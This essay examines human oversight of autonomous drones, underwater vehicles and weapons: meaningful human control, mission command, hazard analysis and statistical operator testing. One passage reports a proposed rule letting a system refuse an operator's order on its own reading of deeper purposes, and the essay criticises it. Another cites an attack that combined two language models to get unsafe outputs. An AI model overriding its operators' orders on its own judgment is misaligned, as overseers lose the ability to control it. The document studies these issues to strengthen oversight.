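In supervised work, a surface ship follows HUGIN. OE Digital's *Remote Supervision* gives the usual maximum distance as 4,000 to 5,000 metres, at which a question and answer take up to seven seconds. The ship regularly sends HUGIN its position (Kongsberg, 2017). The crew receives live sonar images and can change settings or send commands, but HUGIN steers itself. This roughly meets the requirement for continuous oversight, although the link is delayed and unreliable. MTR's *Lessons Learned Military Ops with Hugin AUVs* shows a live map of the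 seabed with gaps where the acoustic link dropped out, so even a supervised HUGIN needs a fallback.

Commercial customers mostly pay for the ship because they need accurate positions, and the ability to intervene is a by-product of the position updates. Kongsberg puts HUGIN's unaided navigation error at 0.08 percent of the distance travelled in a straight line. With position updates from the ship, the error is about one metre for every 1,000 metres of depth. At a depth of 3,000 metres, the supervised vehicle is therefore accurate to about 3 metres, and an unsupervised one would exceed that error in less than 4 kilometres.

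Most defence customers send HUGIN out alone. During mine hunting, this keeps the ship and crew at a safe distance, according to Kongsberg's *HUGIN Family of AUVs*. It also saves money. Kongsberg reports in Unmanned Systems Technology (2024) that a larger model, HUGIN Endurance, completed a mission of several days with no human interaction and no surface ship.

How much a planner can check before launch depends on how the vehicle operates when it works alone. In the simpler form, HUGIN follows a list of if-then instructions that fixes every action beforehand, including when to abort, so the planner can read the list and know what the vehicle might do. In a demonstration that Kongsberg describes, HUGIN detected objects that looked like mines, made a new plan and photographed the most important ones. Before launch, the planner could check the rules for making a plan but could not read the plan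 itself.

The University of Gothenburg lost its HUGIN, named Ran, under Antarctic ice in January 2024. Ran followed a programmed route beneath ice 200 to 500 metres thick, without continuous contact with the ship. According to the university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, the researchers had begun with easier dives outside the ice and gradually worked closer to it. After the last planned dive, Ran did not appear at the meeting point. The crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing, and nobody knows what went wrong. Surfacing, a natural fallback in open water, would have left Ran pressed against the underside of the ice.

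One of the researchers told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that more than 40 missions under ice had given the team confidence. But a vehicle with a 7 percent chance of loss on each dive would survive 40 dives about one time in 18, so that record cannot rule out a substantial risk. The expedition's leader, Anna Wåhlin, said the team had known that this was a likely end for Ran. The risk was reasonable, since the worst likely outcome was losing an expensive machine and its data. In *New HUGIN for the University of Gothenburg to Replace “Ran”*, Kongsberg promises that the replacement will have better navigation and "more robust emergency decision support", but does not explain what the vehicle will do differently.

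### The CODE trials

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme developed software intended to let groups of drones do more than follow a stored plan after losing contact. Previously, a drone that lost its link went back to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). This is predictable, but the drone may fly to a place that its target has already left.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. A human commander set the objectives and supervised the drones at first. The drones then lost communications and GPS for long periods, but kept sharing information, dividing up the work and navigating. They searched for and engaged targets behind simulated air defences, including some that appeared only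 during the mission.

In February 2019, six real drones and up to 14 simulated ones made four more demonstration runs against virtual targets and threats. DARPA reports that they met their objectives even without communications or GPS. CODE showed that a group of drones can replan without a live supervisor, at least on a test range.

The announcements are much weaker evidence that the drones made decisions their commander would have accepted. They include no success rates or figures for how often a drone chose the wrong target. The targets were virtual, so the drones did not have to deal with a family driving past a missile launcher. The real drones also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that were to use the software, and those aircraft would travel about ten times as far while the software worked out a new plan.

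### Whether launching can be an act of control

The commander in the CODE tests had set objectives that covered targets nobody had yet seen. Philosophers and campaigners disagree about whether a person controls an attack made this way.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a person can control a weapon without supervising it as it attacks. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but confuses them with bulldozers and farm machinery. Its commander can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control depends on the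 policy loop. Armies already fire long-range artillery and lay anti-tank mines without being able to supervise each hit.

Wood attaches conditions to this. The people who launch the weapon must understand its limits and act in good faith, and the weapon must not keep learning in the field. He also worries about software that recommends targets, because people may defer to it. A person who approves each recommendation without thinking may exercise less control than one who carefully plans an attack and then cannot intervene.

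Opponents want a human to respond to what happens during the mission. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, wanted it to apply to individual attacks. Human Rights Watch has insisted on control over each attack as well as the overall operation. Wood replies that this would forbid existing missile defences, which often have to fire before a person could react.

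Governments have not settled the dispute. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Days later, talks in Geneva ended without a mandate for a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) cites reports that Ukraine already uses munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. She also warns that a human in the loop may provide only the appearance of control, so requiring live approval would not be enough to ensure control.

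Much depends on how far the situation can change after launch. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the target area at random, on average $\lambda$ times an hour. The probability that at least one enters within $T$ hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If one vehicle enters every ten hours on average, the probability that at least one enters is 1.7 percent over ten minutes, 10 percent over one hour and 45 percent over six hours. If a larger area doubles the traffic, the one-hour figure rises to 18 percent. Limits on time and area can therefore replace much of what a live supervisor does if they are tight, but very little of it if they are loose. Artillery shells are a good precedent for Wood's argument because they land soon after somebody decides to fire them, but mines are a worse one because they can remain active long after the reason for laying them has gone.

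A live link reduces the risk only if somebody would notice the civilian vehicle and stop the weapon in time. If the weapon fires five seconds after finding a target and its operator needs 54 seconds to react, the link does not help. For longer missions, permission that expires is a useful compromise. A weapon that must renew its permission every 30 minutes or return never acts on a human judgement more than half an hour old. Each renewal needs only brief contact, though a jammer could still end the mission.

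### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define what makes control meaningful. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

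The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. It must also respond to the right features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. A coastline drone might similarly learn to look for orange objects instead of people. A supervisor would soon notice it circling lobster buoys, but on a mission without contact it could continue until its battery ran low.

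The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Signing a launch order does not satisfy the condition if the signer does not know how the vehicle behaves after losing its link.

Neither condition requires someone to watch the mission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with advocates of advance control that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that existing military procedures guarantee this. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how the weapon will behave where it is used, whether an enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators understand it. They also thought in 2018 that autonomous weapons were too inflexible to satisfy the tracking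 condition on a confused battlefield.

Wood objects that people control many things that do not track moral reasons. A thermostat cannot detect that a visitor will fall ill in a cold room, but its owner still controls it and is to blame for forgetting the visitor. Similarly, he says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. The gun example weakens his case, because if firing blindly counts as control, control guarantees little. The useful part of Wood's argument for a designer is his requirement that the person who launches a weapon be able to foresee what it will do.

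The two accounts are closer than the objection suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of its operator's. They also accept that designers can meet the condition by simplifying the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. Wood's commander does something similar by launching the anti-tank weapon at night, away from farms. The accounts differ mainly when a farmer is out at night after all. Wood would say that the commander was in control and knowingly took a risk, while under the tracking condition the weapon's inability to recognise a tractor would count against it.

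A system can sometimes track human reasons better by ignoring an order. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, reports a possible rule from later work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, under which the system follows an immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a longer-term one. If a coastline operator regained contact and ordered a drone straight home over a crowded beach, the drone would refuse that route. This works for a short list of fixed limits but is risky as a general rule, because software allowed to interpret its operator's deeper purposes can override almost any order.

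### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command, based on mission command, a philosophy common in Western armies. A commander explains a mission's purpose, intended result and limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Under the proposal, a machine could be the subordinate. This resembles delegation by plays and policies, but the machine also has to interpret the commander's purpose when its instructions do not fit the situation.

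One argument for the change, that constant observation and immediate intervention give an adversary more ways to attack, is partly right. An enemy can jam the link to stop any vehicle that halts when it loses contact, and can locate a vehicle by its transmissions. But the first weakness comes from depending on the link, so a designer can fix it and still keep the link. A vehicle that can continue alone can still listen for an order to stop, and listening does not reveal its position.

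A vehicle working alone is also exposed to other attacks, since an enemy can deceive it with a decoy or a false navigation signal when no human is there to become suspicious. Hepworth and colleagues do not measure either kind of risk, so their argument supports designing for lost links but does not show that less oversight is safer overall. Their own proposal also requires communication between commander and robot.

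They then assess which principles of mission command a machine can satisfy, and compare their answers with those that Robert Bunker gave in 2020.

| What the machine would have to manage | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust with its commander | No | No |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing the commander's understanding of the mission | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
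| Working from the commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Carrying out orders that state only the result wanted | Partly | Yes |
| Using its initiative in a disciplined way | Partly | Yes, within bounds |

The "no" for mutual trust seems right, because a machine cannot trust the commander who has confidence in it. The change from a partial to a full "yes" on four principles is less convincing, because it rests on recent progress in AI, a literature review and a fictional story. Hepworth and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding in this sense. The "yes" for risk acceptance also covers only part of what accepting risk means between people, since a machine can calculate a risk and act on it but has nothing to lose if the action fails.

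In the story, an unmanned ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message fails in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour while it is underway and approves it.

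The vehicle's choice is sensible. On a 40-minute journey, the detour takes 48 seconds longer than the limit allows, and waiting for an answer could take longer than that. But the detour was safe because the story was written that way. The commander might have set the limit because of something the vehicle did not know, such as a minefield beyond the planned route. The order also left out what to do if nobody answered, so the vehicle switched by itself from requesting guidance to acting and reporting.

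A designer can keep the benefit of the vehicle's initiative by separating two kinds of limit. Suppose the commander lets the vehicle add up to 5 percent without asking. Between 5 and 15 percent, it must ask, but may proceed if no answer comes within 30 seconds. Above 15 percent, or anywhere near the minefield, it must stop under cover and keep trying to make contact. The vehicle in the story would still have taken its detour, and the commander would have known beforehand how far it could go. The rules engine in *GURU* can veto an action regardless of its expected benefit, which is a useful safeguard for the outer limits.

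Mission command is therefore a good way to write orders for a vehicle that will lose contact, but calling this "command" does not show that the machine has understood the orders.

### Who answers for harm that nobody could have stopped

Suppose a coastline drone loses its link, after which the operator can do nothing. The drone waits a fixed five minutes, then flies home against the wind. Its battery fails 300 metres short, and it injures someone on the beach.

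Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for responsibility in an earlier decision. They use the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely when they crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. If the operator knew about the wind, the timer and the beach, the mistake was deciding to launch. If the manufacturer wrongly promised in the manual that the drone would allow for wind, it bears more of the responsibility. Users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible.

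There can still be a gap in responsibility between the engineers and the operators. The engineers may know that the timer ignores wind but assume that the operators will allow for it, while the operators accept responsibility for the flight but assume that the software allows for wind. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of being answerable that the tracing condition requires. Hepworth and colleagues argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. They are right that somebody always gave the order, but that person may have had no realistic way of knowing what the machine would do, and blaming them would then be unfair.

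The law can separate compensation from blame. Under strict liability, an organisation can owe damages because its drone caused the injury, even if nobody was careless. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, such as knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that courts may find it hard to enforce responsibility against people who lacked such control. Making the organisation pay seems fairer than prosecuting an operator whose screen was blank, because the organisation chose to fly and can buy insurance.

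Before a flight that may lose contact, the organisation should name one person to approve the fallback. That person needs to know what the vehicle will do if the link fails at each stage, which limits it enforces itself, how long the information behind the plan will stay valid, and whom the vehicle could hurt. They also need the authority to refuse the launch. In the coastline search, one question about the return flight in a headwind could have exposed the fault in the timer.

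## Testing whether the oversight works

Questions like the one about the headwind are easy to miss, so an organisation judging a finished design needs a systematic way to find them. It also needs trials with real operators, because analysis can show that somebody must stop a drone within 20 seconds but not whether they will do it in time.

### Finding out what could go wrong

Traditional hazard analysis examines how each part might break and how likely that is, so it can miss accidents in which every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors signalled touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, and the software shut the engines off 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the legs did this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements.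 The error was much like that of the Watchkeeper computers that registered a landing in mid-air.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for failures of control as well as broken parts. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that matter, such as an injury or a failed search, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a drone over a crowded beach without enough battery to leave. Reversing it gives a constraint: a drone over the beach must always have enough battery to leave.
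2. Draw who controls whom, which orders each controller can give and what feedback comes back.
3. Check how each order could be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too short or too long.
4. Work out why each unsafe order might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. The answers become further constraints and test cases.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include an unsafe order in the analysis even if a safeguard should catch it. This is good advice for unmanned vehicles because crews can switch off safeguards, as a Watchkeeper crew did with the automatic aborts that had twice saved their drone. Leveson and Thomas also report that, in comparative studies, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more. However, Leveson developed the method, so her assessment is not independent, and a longer list of causes doesn't show which ones are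 likely.

### The Valkyrie course

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has applied a version of STPA to a course for operators of Valkyrie, a system of small surveillance drones. The drones avoid collisions, land and search for objects by themselves. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day course with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of real flying. The simulator and the real drones use the same interface.

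Trainees manage up to three drones and switch between two roles. The mission operator assigns tasks and studies what the drones find, while the vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. The next table applies the third step of STPA to a hypothetical order from the mission operator to keep a drone watching a suspicious truck. The entries are illustrations and do not come from the Norwegian analysis.

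| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The mission operator assigns no drone to the truck, and it drives away unseen |
| Wrong for the situation | The drone stays although it needs its remaining battery to get home |
| Badly timed | The order arrives after the truck has entered a wood |
| Too short or too long | The drone leaves before its replacement arrives |

Two people can also create a hazard by giving orders that are each sensible but conflict. For example, the mission operator may tell the drone to stay with the truck while the vehicle operator, seeing that the battery is low, calls it home. Basic STPA offers little guidance on such cases. Kip Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, therefore added four kinds of flawed coordination and nine elements to check, including authority, communication, predictability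 and common understanding. When Johnson tried the method on plans to fly unmanned aircraft alongside crewed ones, it gave insights that the official hazard analysis had not. The Norwegian team followed a later version from *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

The Norwegian researchers analysed voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings, and found three main problems. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or a suggestion, especially while switching roles, and this delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes came so fast that trainees missed other cues. The drones' fallback behaviour worked reliably when the link failed or a battery ran low, but trainees were unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would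 continue its task.

All this happened even though the trainees had followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines, so an inspector who checked only for compliance would have passed them.

Stensrud and colleagues propose that the interface show each task's status and who has authority to command. They also propose software to filter and rank alerts, and training scenarios with an adversary who reacts. Finally, they want to reinforce two fail-safe modules, one of them named Captain Sully. The first two proposals follow directly from the findings. Reinforcing the fail-safe modules does not, because the fallback had worked; the trainees had trouble predicting it. A display line such as "will keep tracking until 30 percent battery, then return" would address that more directly.

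The evidence is thin, coming from two sessions on 1 February 2024, one of which ended early because of strong gusts. Stensrud and colleagues do not report how often each problem occurred. They conclude that the new constraints and training improved operators' grasp of who was in command, but give no before-and-after measurements. They also found breakdowns in all nine elements of coordination, which is not very surprising, since analysts with nine categories to fill tend to find something for each.

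Two of the findings recur elsewhere. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that crews could be unsure who or what had authority over a function, and that floods of alerts could hide the cues they needed. This makes the Norwegian findings more believable, but it cannot show how common the problems are among drone crews.

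A control diagram drawn from manuals may also leave out how people really work. In *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management*, Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2023) drafted their model from documents, then corrected it by watching and questioning warehouse staff. They examined each exchange between a person and a robot for observability, predictability and directability, the three requirements of coactive design. An organisation that already flies drones could check its control diagram the same way, by having someone sit with the crew for a few shifts.

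### Failures that nobody expects

The tests should use failures identified in the hazard analysis. These should include both vehicle faults, such as a damaged propeller, and software errors, such as a recorded position that is wrong by 100 metres or a picture of the kayaker dismissed as a buoy. Both kinds are needed because a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Testers then need to make the conditions hard. The failure should come without warning, late in a long quiet period, while the operator is in charge of the full number of vehicles and using the worst link the organisation is willing to fly on. If the vehicles make frequent requests, one session cannot be both quiet and busy, so testers need to run sessions of each kind. They should also pick the moment of failure at random, because an operator with four coastline drones is busy about 60 percent of the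 time, and a tester who waits for a free moment will never see what happens when the failure comes during an exchange with another drone.

Surprise matters in a test because people handle failures much better when they expect them. In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded well and in similar ways to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly. Similarly, a drone operator who arrives for "failure day" is already looking for a failure and knows that an odd reading is probably the test.

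Landman and colleagues reported in 2018 that pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios handled a surprising problem better than pilots who had practised with predictable ones. The two groups did not differ significantly on tests without the surprise. An organisation that tests its operators only on familiar failures could therefore miss both a weakness in the operators and an improvement in their training.

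Testers should tell operators that staged failures may occur at some point over several weeks of shifts, but not when. They should stage dangerous failures only in the simulator, but can inject milder ones into real flights if a safety pilot with a separate link is ready to take over. Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that simulators leave out some of the pressure of real flying, so a few live trials are worthwhile even if they are too few for statistical analysis.

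| Measure | What to record | Example from the coastline search |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the operator notices, and what gave the failure away | Operator sees the drone drifting, with no alarm |
| Time margin | Time available, minus the time until the vehicle has responded | 20 s available, 15 s used: 5 s to spare |
| Wrong interventions | Needless ones, and ones that make matters worse | Operator lands a healthy drone in the sea |
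| Recovery | Time until every vehicle is back under normal supervision | One drone saved, but another waits two minutes with a swimmer in view |

The average time to intervene can hide dangerous cases. Suppose ten operators take 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 26 and 34 seconds to turn a drone away from the beach. The average is 14 seconds, well under the 20 available, but two drones still reach the beach. Each late intervention should count as a miss, even if the operator noticed the problem and chose the right response.

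Some sessions must contain no failure, because otherwise an operator who aborts every flight at the first sign of trouble would get a perfect score. Testers should also include false alarms and cases where the machine is already recovering on its own, as WK050 was when its pilot cut the engine.

Testers can easily leave out recovery because the immediate crisis has passed. Woods wants them to test how well people and software coordinate when an event disrupts their work, and how they resume while its effects linger. In the coastline search, the trial should continue until the operator has responded to the other drones and reassigned the water that the failed drone was searching.

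### How many trials are enough

Suppose an organisation wants to claim that its operators miss fewer than 5 percent of failures. If the true miss rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no misses in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

At a miss rate of 5 percent, 59 trials without a miss would happen by luck with probability $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 percent. At any higher miss rate, the probability is lower still. Fifty-nine clean trials therefore support the claim with 95 percent confidence, whereas 58 fall just short. Quality Digest gives the same figure for sampling products, using the formula

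$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

where $C$ is the confidence and $R$ the success rate to be shown, with the result rounded up.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials if no misses occur | Trials if one miss occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The organisation has to set the number of trials and the number of misses allowed before it starts. If it plans 59 trials with no misses allowed, but extends the test to 93 trials with one miss allowed whenever it sees a single miss in the first 59, a crew with a 5 percent miss rate has a 7.5 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

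Good crews will also often fail the test that allows no misses. A crew that misses 1 percent of failures has a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. Allowing one miss in 93 trials raises its chance of passing to 76 percent, so the extra 34 trials may be worth running.

The formula applies to identical, independent trials (Collins, 2010, *Binomial Distribution*, US Army Research Laboratory). If six operators each complete ten trials, the 60 results are not independent, because a weak operator will tend to miss several. If results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. Even with no misses, they would then support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 13 percent.

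After the first injected failure, an operator will watch for the second, so the cleanest evidence comes from the first failure that each person meets. If each trial follows three quiet hours, 59 trials need 177 hours of uneventful watching. Most organisations will not do this for every hazard, but they can reserve such trials for the worst hazards that depend on the operator and use shorter sessions to find obvious interface faults.

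Passing every trial in a mixture of conditions also proves little about any one of them. If only five of the 59 trials use a degraded link, and operators miss 20 percent of failures on such a link, they still have a 33 percent chance of catching the failure in all five.

Whether a 5 percent miss rate is good enough depends on how often operators have to step in. If each drone needs a takeover once in 500 flying hours, operators who miss one in 20 will miss one every 10,000 flying hours. An operator who supervises four drones for 20 hours a week would miss one about every two and a half years. This might be acceptable if the drone ends up in the sea, but probably not if it flies into a crowd.

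### When the supervised system plans with language models

Even perfectly independent operators would not be enough if the system they supervised kept changing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military AI, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. They identified eight underlying assumptions that hold less well when an AI agent plans a series of steps and remembers earlier work.

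One assumption is that repeated trials sample the same stable process. An agent given the same order twice may produce different plans, because small differences accumulate from step to step. Testers can run the order many times, with the same software and starting memory, to see how widely the plans vary. If 17 of 20 coastline plans avoid the beach and three cross it, operators need practice with those three. An acceptance trial that produced only the common plan would not test whether anyone notices a plan that crosses the beach.

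Memory can also change an agent's behaviour after testing. Suppose operators reject many pictures of orange buoys, and the agent learns to stop showing them orange objects. It may then never show them the next kayaker in an orange jacket, although nobody has updated the software. Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence can go out of date in this way while the official record shows an unchanged system. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the accepted system, replaying a sample of real inputs through it and comparing its behaviour with that of the system in service.

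An operator may also be unable to tell a sensible change of plan from a mistaken one. If the agent moves two drones to the harbour mouth, it may have new information about the tide, or it may have misunderstood the order. Testers could run matched pairs of trials in which the tide changes in only one, and see whether operators challenge only the unjustified move.

Approval rates are a poor measure of oversight because they rise both when the system improves and when people approve out of habit. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record what operators reject and why. This record is easier to interpret if testers include some proposals they know are bad. For example, if testers deliberately spoil ten of 200 proposals and an operator approves 196, the operator has caught at most four of the ten spoiled ones.

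Testing each agent alone is not enough either. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe results 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a command system, but it shows that models that appear safe when tested separately can be unsafe together. One remedy is to inject errors where agents pass work to one another. A tester might reverse the tide forecast that one agent sends to the route planner, then record whether another agent, a separate checker or the operator catches the error.

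Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can at best support narrow claims, such as that an agent is reliable for a stated task within stated limits. They recommend that fixed rules check the agent's most consequential actions before they take effect, and that each approval have an expiry condition and a named owner. These recommendations are sensible, but the researchers ran no experiments, and many of the methods they discuss are new and untried in military command. Their work helps designers test the agent, but it leaves out methods for testing whether a human can supervise it, which they call the largest gap. Trials with operators are still needed.

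### An acceptance checklist

The checklist below turns "a human can intervene" into claims an organisation can test. The pass marks are examples for the coastline search, and other missions will need their own.

| Claim | Test | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who commands each drone | Pause at random, including during role changes and shift handovers, and ask each person separately | All answers match the system's record in 59 pauses |
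| The operator stops each assigned hazard in time | Inject it without warning, at full load and on the worst permitted link | No late or missed intervention in 59 independent trials, or one in 93 |
| The drone handles hazards that are too fast for the operator | Repeat the hazard with nobody at the controls | The drone turns away from the beach every time in 299 simulated runs |
| The operator does not make things worse | Mix in normal flights, false alarms and automatic recoveries | No harmful intervention in 59 such runs |
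| Consent and veto are real decisions | Seed bad proposals among good ones, at the usual pace | The operator rejects all of 59 bad proposals before they take effect |
| The operator can predict the fallback | Cut the link at random and ask what the drone will do next | The answer matches what the drone does in 59 cuts |
| The crew recovers | Continue after the failure until supervision is normal again | Every waiting drone has an answer within two minutes |
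| The evidence is still current | Compare the system, its memory, the crew and the number of drones with those tested | No unexplained difference; otherwise repeat the affected trials |

Hazards in the second row take the most effort to test, so the hazard analysis should put as few there as possible. Each hazard that the designer moves to the third row, by giving the drone a boundary or an automatic stop, removes a set of trials with people. Simulated runs without an operator take little effort, so a miss rate below 1 percent is a practical requirement for the third row. The results are only as reliable as the simulator, and the runs must vary the wind, the position error and the direction of approach, because 299 identical flights provide no more evidence than one.

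A design that fails a test may still be usable in a narrower form. If operators turn drones away from the beach in time when they supervise three but not when they supervise four, the organisation can approve three. It could also keep four and let the drones enforce the boundary themselves. It would then have to repeat the trials of the operators' other tasks, because people watch a drone differently once they know it will stop by itself.
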